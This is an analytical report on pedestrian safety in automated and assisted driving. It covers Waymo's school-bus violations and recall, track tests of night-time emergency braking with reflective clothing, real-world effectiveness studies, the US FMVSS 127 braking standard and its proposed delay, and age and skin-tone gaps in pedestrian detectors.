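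NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, traces the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025. Waymo had designed its cars to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on. As with Cruise's decision to pull over, a rule meant to keep traffic moving overrode the need to stay still. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected systems by 17 November and recalled the old software in December. It knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

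NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes another violation, on 12 January 2026, with a different cause. A Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were still out.

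After the Cruise crash, Koopman proposed that a car should get a human's permission before moving. That would not have helped here, because a human gave the wrong answer. A safer design would keep the car stationary while its own sensors detect flashing lights or an extended stop arm, whatever the human answers. This would occasionally leave a car stuck behind a bus with a broken light.

Five human drivers also passed the same bus that morning, three of them after the Waymo had stopped for it in the opposite direction. But Waymo can correct a fault in every car at once, so violations that continue after a recall are more worrying than the same number by unconnected drivers.

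On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the violations under review had occurred after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. But schools were closed for part of that time, and a car gets a citation only if a camera or a police officer catches it.

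## Track tests of emergency braking at night and with reflective clothing

A crash happens only once, so investigators can rarely tell how much the light or the victim's clothes contributed to it. On a test track, engineers can drive a car toward a dummy repeatedly and change one thing at a time. IIHS tested pedestrian automatic emergency braking this way at night and published the results in January 2025. Two of the three cars it tested never braked for a dummy wearing reflective strips like those on a road worker's clothing.

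### The IIHS clothing tests

In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three small SUVs from the 2023 model year: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Each car drove at 25 mph towards a crosswalk while an adult-sized dummy crossed from the near side of the road in some runs and the far side in others.

The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, a reflective running jacket with black trousers, or black clothes with reflective strips 3 cm wide on the limbs and joints. The researchers lit the crosswalk to an average of 0, 10 or 20 lux, and the Federal Highway Administration recommends 20. The cars used their low beams, except in one set of runs with high beams, a dummy in black and no street lighting. The researchers ran each combination up to three times, but skipped the third run if the car either barely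 slowed or almost stopped in both of the first two.

The cars hit the dummy in 59 percent of 167 runs. The Honda CR-V hit it in 84 percent of its 55 runs, the Mazda CX-5 in 88 percent of 59, and the Subaru Forester in one of 53. These rates count contact at any speed, so they slightly understate how well the CX-5 performed. It hit the dummy slightly more often than the CR-V did, but it cut its speed by an average of 41 percent, compared with 22 percent for the CR-V.

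The table gives the average speed reduction for the Honda and the Mazda, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025).

| Car | Street lighting | Black | White | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | Black, high beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
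| CX-5 | None | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% | 68% |
| CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% | Not tested |
| CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% | Not tested |

The Forester's only collision came with the reflective strips at 10 lux. IIHS writes that the car still slowed by more than 80 percent in that run, but this seems to be a mistake. The 82 percent in its table is an average for all the runs with strips at 10 lux, and the total of 53 runs implies that there were five of them. If the car stopped completely in the other four, it slowed by only about 10 percent in the run that ended in a collision.

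More street lighting helped both of the weaker cars brake for a dummy in black. With the dummy in white, however, the CR-V slowed by 95 percent at 10 lux but only 62 percent at 20 lux, and the CX-5 also did slightly worse as the light increased. Kidd and Spivey still found no evidence that extra light made braking worse. That is reasonable, because each average comes from about four to six runs, and two complete failures in six would be enough to produce the CR-V's drop. They ran no statistical tests on so few runs.

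The CR-V never braked for the jacket. The CX-5 braked harder for the jacket than for black clothes in the dark and at 10 lux, but less hard at 20 lux. The strips were the only clothing for which neither car braked at any light level.

### Why reflective strips might hide a person

Reflective strips send a headlight's beam back towards the car, so they look far brighter than the clothes around them. Drivers quickly recognise strips moving at the wrists, knees and ankles as someone walking. Psychologists call this biological motion perception, and workwear makers put strips on the limbs and joints to make use of it.

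A pedestrian detector may be unable to recognize separate reflective strips as one human figure. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have registered the strips as separate shapes. If so, the detector might give each strip, or the whole figure, a confidence score below the detection threshold.

The strips could also wash out the image. A camera that shortens its exposure for very bright strips will record the black clothes between them as even darker. If it keeps the exposure long, the glare may spread and blur the outline of the body. Washout would explain the CR-V's failure with the jacket better than broken-up shapes would, since the jacket is one large reflective surface.

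There is good evidence that the strips caused the failures, because the CX-5 slowed by 30 to 84 percent for the dummy in the same black clothes without strips. How the strips caused them is unclear, according to the researchers, who recorded how the cars braked but not the detectors' output. A carmaker could find out by replaying the camera images through its own software and checking the confidence scores.

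Two of the three cars had radar as well as cameras. These were presumably the two that failed, the Honda and the Mazda, since IIHS lists an earlier Forester as camera-only. Reflective strips should make little difference to a radar echo, so these two cars seem to brake only if the camera recognises a person.

Three cars are too few to show how common the problem is. The tests also used only one dummy and one speed. The reflective strips were on black clothing, whereas road workers usually wear them on bright orange or yellow fabric, which Kidd and Spivey thought might preserve the human outline.

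### The AAA tests

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, tested the effect of reflective workwear on automatic emergency braking. *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) covers a 2024 Honda Accord and the 2025 Toyota Camry, Chevrolet Malibu and Tesla Model 3. Each car drove at 25 mph towards an adult dummy that crossed at walking pace. At night the cars used low beams, and there was no street lighting. When a car gave a collision warning, its driver released the accelerator but did not brake.

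AAA had run the same night test in 2019 on earlier versions of the four models, which hit the dummy in all 16 runs without braking. The newer cars avoided it in 12 of 20 runs. AAA then repeated the test with the dummy in a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material, which met the highest US class for high-visibility clothing. The table shows how many of five runs each car completed without hitting the dummy.

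| Car | Day, ordinary clothes | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary clothes | Night, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The 60 percent figure averages results from a Camry that never hit the dummy and a Malibu that hit it in four out of five runs, so a buyer can't assume that a new car will perform close to the average.

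Darkness reduced the time the Accord had to brake. By day, with the dummy in ordinary clothes, the car always began to brake 11 to 12 metres away. At night, it began 9.9, 8.9 and 5.9 metres away in three runs and did not react in the other two. From 25 mph, a car braking as hard as these did needs about 6 metres to stop. The Accord therefore had more than enough room in the first two of these night runs, but hit the dummy at 11 mph in the third.

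High-visibility clothing raised the number of successful runs at night only from 12 to 13. It helped the Malibu but made the Accord fail in all five runs, with no warning or braking. The Accord had braked for the same outfit every time in daylight, so the colour or cut of the clothes alone can't explain its failure at night. The most likely cause is the reflection of the headlights, and the fluorescent fabric behind the reflective strips did not prevent the failure. The Accord and the CR-V are both Hondas and may share software, so the two studies could have found the same fault.

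The Tesla Model 3 did better than the Accord, but with little margin. At night, with the dummy in ordinary clothes, the Camry braked automatically about 13 metres from the dummy and the Tesla only about 3 metres from it. By then the Tesla had slowed to roughly 19 mph, because its electric motor slows the car when the driver releases the accelerator. If the driver had missed the warning and kept going at 25 mph, a car braking at the same point would have hit the dummy at about 17 mph. The software might have braked earlier in that case, but AAA did not test it.

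In daylight, the Tesla never applied its automatic brakes for the dummy in ordinary clothes, and it hit the dummy at about 16 mph in two of the five runs. Slowing from the motor was enough to avoid an impact in only the other three, although AAA writes that it was enough to avoid one.

Tow-truck drivers and other roadside workers are most at risk from a fault like the Accord's. Vehicles struck and killed an average of 23 roadside assistance workers a year between 2020 and 2024, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*. Neither study tested a worker standing or crouching beside a broken-down car, which is more typical than walking across the road.

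Reflective clothing is still worth wearing despite these results, because the driver remains the main protection against a crash and the clothing helps drivers recognise a person at night. Emergency braking matters when the driver has failed to react, and high-visibility clothing made it work better in some cars, including the Malibu. Unlike printed patterns designed to deceive detectors, workwear is meant to make its wearer easier to notice, so carmakers should adapt the software to the clothing.

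### How much the systems help on real roads

The most widely quoted estimate is that pedestrian emergency braking prevents 27 percent of pedestrian crashes. It comes from Cicchino's *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (2022), which examined police-reported crashes of cars from the 2017 to 2020 model years. She chose models on which the system was optional, so that she could compare otherwise identical cars with and without it. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reports that the sample included nearly 1,500 crashes and that she also accounted for headlight quality and the drivers' age and sex.

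Cicchino used two methods. One compared pedestrian crashes per insured car per year. The other compared each group's pedestrian crashes with its crashes of a kind the system can't affect, a measure of how much the cars were driven. The reduction was 25 to 27 percent for all pedestrian crashes and 29 to 30 percent for those that caused an injury.

For nearly 650 of the crashes, Cicchino also knew the lighting and the speed limit. Cars with the system had 32 percent lower odds of a pedestrian crash in daylight and 33 percent lower odds under artificial light at night, dawn or dusk. She found no benefit on dark roads without street lighting, at speed limits of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning.

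A large overall benefit and no benefit on dark roads are compatible, because most pedestrian crashes happen where there is light. In 2020, dark, unlit roads accounted for about 14 percent of US pedestrian crashes but 36 percent of the fatal ones. Suppose the system prevents none of the crashes on those roads and 32.5 percent of the others. The overall reductions would then be

all crashes: 0.86 × 32.5% ≈ 28%

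fatal crashes: 0.64 × 32.5% ≈ 21%

The first result is very close to Cicchino's 27 percent. The second is probably too high, because many fatal crashes also happen on fast roads, where she found no benefit when light and dark conditions were combined.

If 14 percent of the 650 crashes happened on unlit roads, the finding for dark roads is based on only about 90 crashes, too few to rule out a modest benefit. The track tests, however, agree with the finding.

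A larger and newer study found a much smaller overall benefit. PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and NHTSA share data, linked equipment data for 98 million cars to police reports from 16 states. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (PARTS, 2025) estimates that pedestrian emergency braking prevented 8.5 percent of frontal injury crashes with people outside vehicles (95 percent interval 3.6 to 13.2). For fatal and serious crashes, the estimate is 10 percent (interval 1.5 to 17.8). The low figure is more credible because the carmakers involved had no obvious reason to want one.

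Part of the gap between 27 and 8.5 percent may come from how the two studies adjusted for differences between cars. In an earlier report from the same project, PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), cars with the system had 14.3 frontal crashes with people outside vehicles for every 1,000 crashes in which another vehicle hit them from behind, compared with 19.5 for cars without it. Before adjustment, the reduction was therefore 26 percent, almost the same as Cicchino's result. It shrank to 9 percent once PARTS had adjusted for other differences between the cars, their drivers and the conditions.

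The adjustment is uncertain because few cars from 2020 onwards lack the system, so PARTS had to assume that crash rates kept following the trend of the 2015 to 2019 models. Cicchino's comparison of identical models largely avoids this problem, but the buyers who chose the system may have been more careful drivers. PARTS also counted cyclists and scooter riders, whom some systems may be unable to detect, so its figure may understate the benefit to people on foot. The true reduction for these cars probably lies between the two estimates, and the 27 percent that Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) still quotes looks like the upper end.

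PARTS did not find that the benefit changed with the light, but its data included too few crashes to detect such a change reliably. Researchers in Europe and elsewhere have raised similar doubts about the size of the benefit. Amin, Kullgren and Tingvall (2025), in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems to reduce risk of crash*, found that the benefit varied with light, weather and speed, and could not confirm that the systems make injuries less severe.

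Emergency braking can explain only a small part of the projected 7 percent fall in US pedestrian deaths in 2025. If the system prevents a tenth of pedestrian deaths, and cars with it replace 5 percent of the cars on the road each year, deaths fall by about half a percent a year.

These crash figures all come from older cars than the ones AAA tested. The PARTS estimates were higher for cars from 2020 to 2023 than for earlier ones, though the difference could be due to chance. If the improvement on AAA's track carries over to real roads, future studies should find a benefit in the dark. But AAA tested at 25 mph, and traffic on many of the deadliest roads is much faster.

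### Later ratings and carmakers' changes

IIHS began rating night-time braking before the clothing study. While designing the test, it drove eight small SUVs on a dark track. The one car with radar alone, a Volkswagen Taos, did about as well in the dark as by day, but its daytime result was the worst of the eight. The best two at night, a Toyota C-HR and a Ford Bronco Sport, combined a camera with radar. Three other cars with the same combination did no better than two that had only cameras. The C-HR did best on low beams even though IIHS rated its headlights poor. Good software therefore seems to matter at least as much as the choice of sensors or headlights.

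IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) reported that only four of 23 vehicles earned the top grade in the first official night ratings, and more than half earned a basic score or no credit. By January 2025, IIHS reported that carmakers were working on the problem in response to its ratings. Its president, David Harkey, said that some also needed to "tweak" their systems to cope with reflective clothing.

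IIHS has since combined day and night performance in one pedestrian rating, and in 2026 it began requiring a good rating for its highest award. The Forester and the Camry earned that award in March, according to IIHS (2026). The Accord earned the lower award, which requires at least an acceptable pedestrian rating. The CR-V earned neither, but that doesn't show how well it brakes for pedestrians, because the awards also depend on crash tests and headlights.

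Mazda redesigned the CX-5 for 2026, and IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026) reports that the new model has a good pedestrian rating. The rating suggests that Mazda's system works well at night, but it doesn't show that the car now brakes for someone in reflective strips, because the dummies in the standard test, as IIHS described it in 2025, wear black shirts and blue trousers.

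Kidd and Spivey warn that carmakers may tune their software too closely to the standard dummies, and they recommend varying the dummies' clothes. The 2023 CR-V, for example, had received the second-highest IIHS grade for night-time braking, but in the clothing study it never slowed for the reflective jacket or the reflective strips.

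## The US standard for pedestrian braking and its proposed delay

A carmaker can sell a car that does badly in the IIHS ratings, but not one that fails a federal safety standard. In May 2024, NHTSA adopted a standard for automatic emergency braking that includes braking for pedestrians in the dark, and gave large carmakers until 1 September 2029 to comply. On 24 November 2026, it proposed moving that deadline to 1 September 2031. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the proposal, although some outlets reported the delay as settled.

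### What the standard requires

Congress ordered a braking standard in the infrastructure law of November 2021. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* sets out the resulting standard, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127. The standard applies to new cars, pickups and other light vehicles rated at up to 10,000 pounds fully loaded.

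Most of these vehicles already brake automatically to some extent. In 2016, 20 carmakers voluntarily promised to fit automatic braking, and IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have now done so on nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. But the promise covered low-speed braking for a vehicle ahead, and most deaths occur above those speeds, at more than 25 mph. NHTSA also doubted that consumer ratings would be enough, because pedestrian braking protects people outside the car, which gives buyers less reason to pay for it.

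NHTSA (2024) summarises the standard's four requirements:

- The car must warn the driver and brake by itself when a collision is imminent. For pedestrians, this applies between 6.2 and 45.3 mph, and for vehicles ahead it applies up to 90.1 mph.
- In the track tests, the car must not touch the pedestrian dummy or the dummy vehicle at all.
- The car must pass two false-activation tests, which check that it doesn't brake when it has no reason to.
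- The car must detect faults in the system, including those caused by an obstructed sensor, and show the driver a warning light.

The pedestrian tests cover people crossing the road, a child emerging from behind an obstruction, and people standing in the lane or walking along it. NHTSA runs them in daylight and darkness. A car has to brake for pedestrians at speeds up to 45.3 mph, but it has to avoid contact only under the track-test conditions.

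### What the tests leave out

NHTSA specifies the dummy's size, posture and appearance so that different laboratories get the same result. But a carmaker can pass without showing that its car detects people who look different from the dummy. Two of the three cars in the IIHS study failed to brake for a dummy wearing reflective strips, and a car with the same fault could meet the standard because the tests do not vary the dummy's clothing.

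The tests also leave out bad weather, printed patterns that hide people from detectors, and reflective workwear. Starting with clear weather makes sense, because 72 percent of fatal rear-end crashes happen in it. The printed patterns are a lower priority for a road safety standard, because few pedestrians want to hide from cars. Omitting reflective workwear is the hardest to defend, because people wear it every night and a laboratory could easily put it on a dummy.

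The required warning light could help with the problem NHTSA is investigating at Tesla, where cameras lost their view and the software did not detect this in time. Mud on a camera clearly counts as an obstruction, but it's less clear whether low sun does. The system must also warn the driver if it reduces its own performance below the standard, but it will not give that warning for glare it has not detected.

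### How many lives it would save

NHTSA estimates that each year the standard will save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries. These figures include people in cars that would otherwise hit the vehicle ahead, so pedestrians account for only part of these totals.

The estimate is modest compared with the number of deaths. Crashes killed 6,272 pedestrians in 2019, and the front of a light vehicle hits about 65 percent of pedestrians who die, or roughly 4,100 that year. Rear-end crashes killed another 1,798 people. By this estimate, the standard would prevent about 6 percent of these roughly 5,900 deaths, which is plausible because it mostly improves a function new cars already have.

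NHTSA put the standard's cost at $354 million a year, according to a translated Reuters report, Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*. That is about $22 per vehicle if carmakers sell 16 million a year. The estimated net benefit over the vehicles' lifetime is $5.82 billion to $7.26 billion. If both figures refer to one year's production, as seems likely, the benefits would exceed the cost even if it were ten times higher.

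### The dispute over zero contact

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers, petitioned NHTSA in June 2024 to reconsider the standard. Toyota, Volkswagen and the small sports-car maker Glickenhaus also petitioned. They objected most strongly to the ban on any contact and asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 6.2 mph.

This would have made less difference than it seems. A car braking at 7 m/s² needs about half a metre to stop from 6.2 mph, so it could have started braking that much later and still passed. At 25 mph, a car covers that distance in a twentieth of a second. The Alliance pointed out that the timing of braking had varied by at least 0.15 seconds in NHTSA's own tests at 10 to 25 mph. A car travelling at 25 mph that brakes 0.15 seconds too late to stop short of the dummy hits it at about 11 mph, which would fail under either rule.

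Being hit at 6 mph, roughly the speed in the Santa Monica crash, is far less dangerous for a pedestrian than being hit at 25 mph, but it could still badly hurt a frail person. A standard that allows no contact is also easier to enforce than one that allows contact at low speed.

The petitioners also wanted NHTSA to allow more than one attempt at each test, for example by passing a car that avoided contact in five runs out of seven. NHTSA refused, and it set no limit on how often it may test a car. The table shows how likely a car is to pass 20 different tests under each rule, assuming that all runs are independent and have the same chance of success.

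| Share of runs in which the car avoids contact | Passes all 20 tests, one run each | Passes all 20 tests, at least 5 of 7 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 99.9% |
| 95% | 36% | 93% |
| 90% | 12% | 59% |
| 80% | 1% | 4% |

The Alliance has a better case on repeated runs than on low-speed contact. Allowing them would let many good cars pass that would otherwise fail, but hardly any bad ones. However, a car that hits the dummy in one run out of ten would still pass more than half the time. Under NHTSA's rule, carmakers have to design in a larger safety margin, which is probably what the agency wants.

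### Can cars meet the standard?

A federal standard must be practicable, but NHTSA can legally require carmakers to develop technology that does not yet fully exist. The agency therefore did not need to find a car that already met every requirement.

The Alliance still argued that the evidence was thin. No vehicle in NHTSA's 2020 research had met all the requirements for pedestrians and vehicles ahead. In tests of 2023 models, only one vehicle had avoided the vehicle ahead at every speed and in every scenario, though not in every run of the hardest test. NHTSA replied that this vehicle cost less than the average new car and that its maker had not designed it to meet the standard. It also cited IIHS tests at 43.5 mph, in which 10 percent of 2023 models and 56 percent of 2024 models always avoided a stationary vehicle.

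Such fast progress supports NHTSA's view that 2029 was realistic, but a stationary car is a much easier target than a pedestrian at night. It is also somewhat inconsistent to count a car that sometimes fails as evidence that cars can comply with a rule that allows no failures.

In November 2024, NHTSA kept the ban on contact and the 2029 deadline. It clarified the rules on warning sounds and symbols and corrected the hidden-pedestrian test, which had been stricter than intended for very narrow vehicles. It refused to let carmakers fit a switch solely for turning off automatic braking.

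### From the lawsuit to the proposed delay

The Alliance sued on 17 January 2025 in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Three days later, the new Trump administration froze pending regulations, and NHTSA (2025) postponed the November amendments until 20 March. In February, the Department of Transportation asked the court to pause the case while it reviewed the standard. The Alliance did not object, and the court agreed within four days. The case was still on hold in spring 2026, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, which describes carmakers as "in limbo".

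The November 2026 proposal would give small manufacturers, and companies that finish or alter vehicles, until September 2032 to comply. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* describes a proposed rule, although its headline suggests a final decision. The public can comment for 60 days after the proposal appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, so the comment period will close in late January 2027 at the earliest.

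NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, explained the proposed delay by saying that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The announcement doesn't state how many cars were tested or how often they failed, and it doesn't separate results for pedestrians from those for vehicles ahead. The finding is believable, given how often cars failed AAA's night tests at only 25 mph.

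But it is weak evidence about how cars will perform in 2029. Carmakers must have designed most of their 2025 models before NHTSA adopted the standard in May 2024, so these cars show what the industry built without a legal requirement. AAA's night tests also showed a large improvement since 2019. If that rate of progress continues, some cars will probably meet the standard by 2029, though perhaps not every model.

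NHTSA's other reason is that some models would not be ready in time. In a passage of its notice quoted by Land Line's *NHTSA*, the agency warns that carmakers might be unable to certify some vehicles and so could not sell them. Carmakers make engineering decisions years before a car goes on sale, so they can't wait until 2029 to find out whether their systems are good enough. This is a real problem, but a delay only helps if carmakers know which requirements they will have to meet. NHTSA is also asking for comments on whether the core requirements are practicable, so a carmaker may now wait to see whether the agency relaxes them.

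Carmakers have themselves complained about this kind of uncertainty. In comments summarised in the Federal Register (2025), the Alliance welcomed NHTSA's attempt to align with Euro NCAP, the European rating programme, in rating how well cars protect the pedestrians they hit. But it objected that late test procedures were causing "unnecessary uncertainty".

### The risk of needless braking

John Bozzella, the Alliance's president, welcomed the proposal. According to Boursorama, he warned that without substantial changes the standard would make cars brake erratically and confuse drivers, and that carmakers might withdraw some models. In 2024 he had predicted that the standard would raise prices and do little to improve safety.

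The ban on contact does create pressure to brake early. A car that needs 39 metres to stop from 45 mph would cover that distance in 1.9 seconds without braking. In that time, someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 2.7 metres. The car must therefore start to react while a person approaching from the side is still 2.7 metres from its path and could easily stop at the kerb. At 25 mph, the person would be 1.8 metres from its path. Pedestrians often do stop at the kerb, unlike the dummies used in track tests, and the driver may then see the braking as a mistake.

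Better path prediction and harder braking, which lets the car wait longer before it brakes, can reduce this conflict but not remove it. The two false-activation tests also cover very few of the situations in which a car might brake needlessly. Truck drivers have reported automatic braking for the shadow of an overpass, and Land Line reports that NHTSA has been investigating 18 complaints about false braking in Freightliner trucks since 2023. Some of the trucks came to a complete stop in the traffic lane. The standard doesn't cover these trucks, but the complaints show why NHTSA is right to ask carmakers for data on unexpected braking. The number of false activations per million miles, and of rear-end crashes that follow, would be far more useful than predictions that drivers will be frustrated.

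Another of the Alliance's main objections is that it is unrealistic to require cars to stop for a vehicle ahead from as much as 62 mph. This has little to do with pedestrians, because that speed is well above the range for pedestrian braking. NHTSA could postpone only the hardest tests and keep 2029 for the rest. It proposed something similar in 2023, which would have given carmakers an extra year for some of the pedestrian tests.

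### The objections to a delay

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of consumer, medical and police groups and insurers, opposes both the delay and any weakening of the standard. In its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), the group argues that carmakers already had more than five years to comply and that 90 percent of new cars have some form of automatic braking. The second point is weaker than it looks, because a system that brakes for a stationary car at 20 mph may be nowhere near good enough to avoid a pedestrian in the dark.

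The argument about lives is stronger. Once every car on the road complies, the standard would save about as many lives each year as one model year of cars would save over its lifetime. Delaying it for two model years could therefore lead to about 724 more deaths, spread over the many years those cars remain in use. If NHTSA's figure of 362 is right, this is an upper estimate, because some carmakers would comply early and the delay would also avoid any deaths caused by needless braking. NHTSA's announcement includes no estimate of the lives lost to the delay.

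Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety also finds it confusing that the government is speeding up the introduction of driverless cars, which rely on automatic braking, while it considers the same technology unready in ordinary cars. The two positions can be compatible, because a robotaxi can carry several lidars and a powerful computer that would be too expensive for a family car. Waymo's good injury record is also a reason to trust its system, but it doesn't justify trusting driverless cars in general.

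### What the standard does not test in a driverless car

FMVSS No. 127 tests whether a car brakes in an emergency. Engineers set the car's speed as it approaches the dummy, so the test can't show whether a driverless system would have chosen a sensible speed. That choice of speed is the issue still in dispute in the Santa Monica crash. The standard also doesn't test what a car does after hitting someone, which is when Cruise's robotaxi did the most to make matters worse.

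A separate federal programme might have examined some of these decisions. NHTSA had proposed the Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program (AV STEP) for manufacturers, fleet operators and companies that install automated driving systems. It withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). AV STEP would have been voluntary, so a company with poor safety practices could have stayed out. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended compulsory safety reports, which would have covered such companies too.

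NHTSA has since focused on adapting existing standards to cars without human controls. In October 2026 it proposed new lighting rules, including optional cyan lamps to mark self-driving vehicles, and it scheduled a December workshop on exemptions and guidance for automated driving (Legal 500, *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives*, 2026).

On the day it withdrew AV STEP, the agency also proposed changing FMVSS No. 135, the general brake standard, so that a car without a human driver would no longer need a brake pedal. Such a car would still have to stop within the existing distances, but according to Mondaq, NHTSA would measure them from the moment the software sends the braking command. This would exclude the time the software takes to recognise a person and decide to brake. In Tempe, Uber's software spent more than four seconds on those steps.

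## Which pedestrians detectors miss more often

Track tests use a few standard dummies, but real pedestrians differ in height, posture, clothing and skin tone. To find out whether such differences matter, *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) ran eight detectors on street photographs and compared their miss rates for different groups. In the latest version of the study, the detectors missed an average of 43.9 percent of children and 23.8 percent of adults. They missed women about as often as men, and darker-skinned people about as often as lighter-skinned people.

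The researchers, from Peking University, King's College London and two other universities, tested eight neural networks that other teams had already trained. Four, including YOLOX, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, detect many kinds of object, and the other four, including PRNet, specialise in pedestrians. The 8,311 test images came from cameras on cars in Europe and the United States, about a quarter of them from a European night-time set. A detector counted as finding a person if its box and the human annotator's box had an IoU above 50 percent.

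Two people independently labelled each pedestrian as male or female and as a child or an adult from the photograph alone, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed well, but they didn't know anyone's age and may have made the same mistakes, such as labelling a tall twelve-year-old as an adult. They labelled only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and almost fully visible, which left 19,524 adults and 591 children.

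### A skin-tone gap that disappeared

The skin-tone labels came from an earlier study, *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (2019). Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern paid online workers to sort people in BDD100K, a collection of American street images, into lighter and darker groups on the Fitzpatrick scale, which rates how easily skin burns. The study included only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels, because annotators often disagreed about smaller figures.

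In their own test, Wilson and colleagues found that the gap between skin tones depended on how accurately a detector had to place its box. They scored eight models by average precision, which combines recall and precision across all confidence thresholds. When the required IoU was 75 percent, the average score was 67.1 for lighter-skinned people and 55.9 for darker-skinned people. At 50 percent, the scores were 92.0 and 91.4. The models therefore seem to have found both groups about equally often but placed the boxes less accurately around darker-skinned people. A badly placed box can distort a car's estimate of distance, but that is usually less serious than missing the person. The test included only 100 darker-skinned people, and the researchers calculated that the scores for this group could be off by as much as 17 points.

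The first version of the study by Li and colleagues seemed to provide much stronger evidence of a gap. King's College London publicised its figures in *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023), but the latest version of the study no longer supports the figure for skin tone.

| Groups compared | Miss rates, first version | Gap (points) | Miss rates, latest version | Gap (points) |
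|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children and adults | 46.6% and 26.9% | 19.7 | 43.9% and 23.8% | 20.1 |
| Women and men | 24.3% and 23.2% | 1.1 | 21.5% and 20.3% | 1.2 |
| Darker and lighter skin | 38.6% and 31.1% | 7.5 | 29.7% and 30.2% | −0.4 |

Nearly all of the original skin-tone gap came from two detectors, YOLOX and RetinaNet. Both missed 38.8 percent of darker-skinned people, but they missed 8.1 and 10.8 percent of lighter-skinned people, respectively. The average gap across the other six detectors was 0.2 percentage points. The latest version groups images into three levels of contrast, and at each level both YOLOX and RetinaNet missed fewer than 6 percent of darker-skinned people.

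The difference between the two versions is most likely due to an error in the first run. The miss rates for children are the same in both versions for the four pedestrian detectors but differ for the four general detectors, which all came from the same software toolkit. This suggests that the researchers reran the general detectors and got different results.

The figure of 7.5 percent is therefore out of date, although it still appears in the press release. But the new result covers 789 darker-skinned people, too few to rule out a gap of three or four points in a single detector. All of them were large in the image, so a gap could still exist for people further away, whose skin tone the annotators couldn't judge reliably.

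### From percentage points to missed people

A gap of 20 percentage points can mean very different things, depending on how many people a detector misses overall. Using the average miss rates, if 100 children and 100 adults are in view, the detectors miss about 44 children and 24 adults. The ratio is

43.89% / 23.75% ≈ 1.85

so a child is almost twice as likely to be missed. For individual detectors the ratio varies much more than the gap does. The table takes its adult figures for the two named detectors from a check in which the researchers used 80 percent of the adults.

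| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight | 23.8% | 43.9% | 20.1 | 1.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.9 | 5.0 |
| PRNet | 44.4% | 61.3% | 16.9 | 1.4 |

Faster R-CNN misses fewer than half as many children as PRNet, so a parent should prefer it, even though it looks far more unfair by the ratio. The ratio measures how unevenly a detector spreads its errors, but the danger to children depends on their miss rate.

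The ratio between the miss rates for children and adults can grow because a car's camera records each person in many frames. If errors were independent from frame to frame, the average detector would miss an adult in three consecutive frames 1.3 percent of the time and a child 8.5 percent of the time, more than six times as often. But if it misses the same people in every frame, it still misses children 1.85 times as often as adults.

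An overall score can easily hide a high miss rate for children, because they made up only about 3 percent of the people in the test. If the detectors had missed every child, their overall miss rate would have risen from about 24.3 to 26.0 percent.

### Small figures

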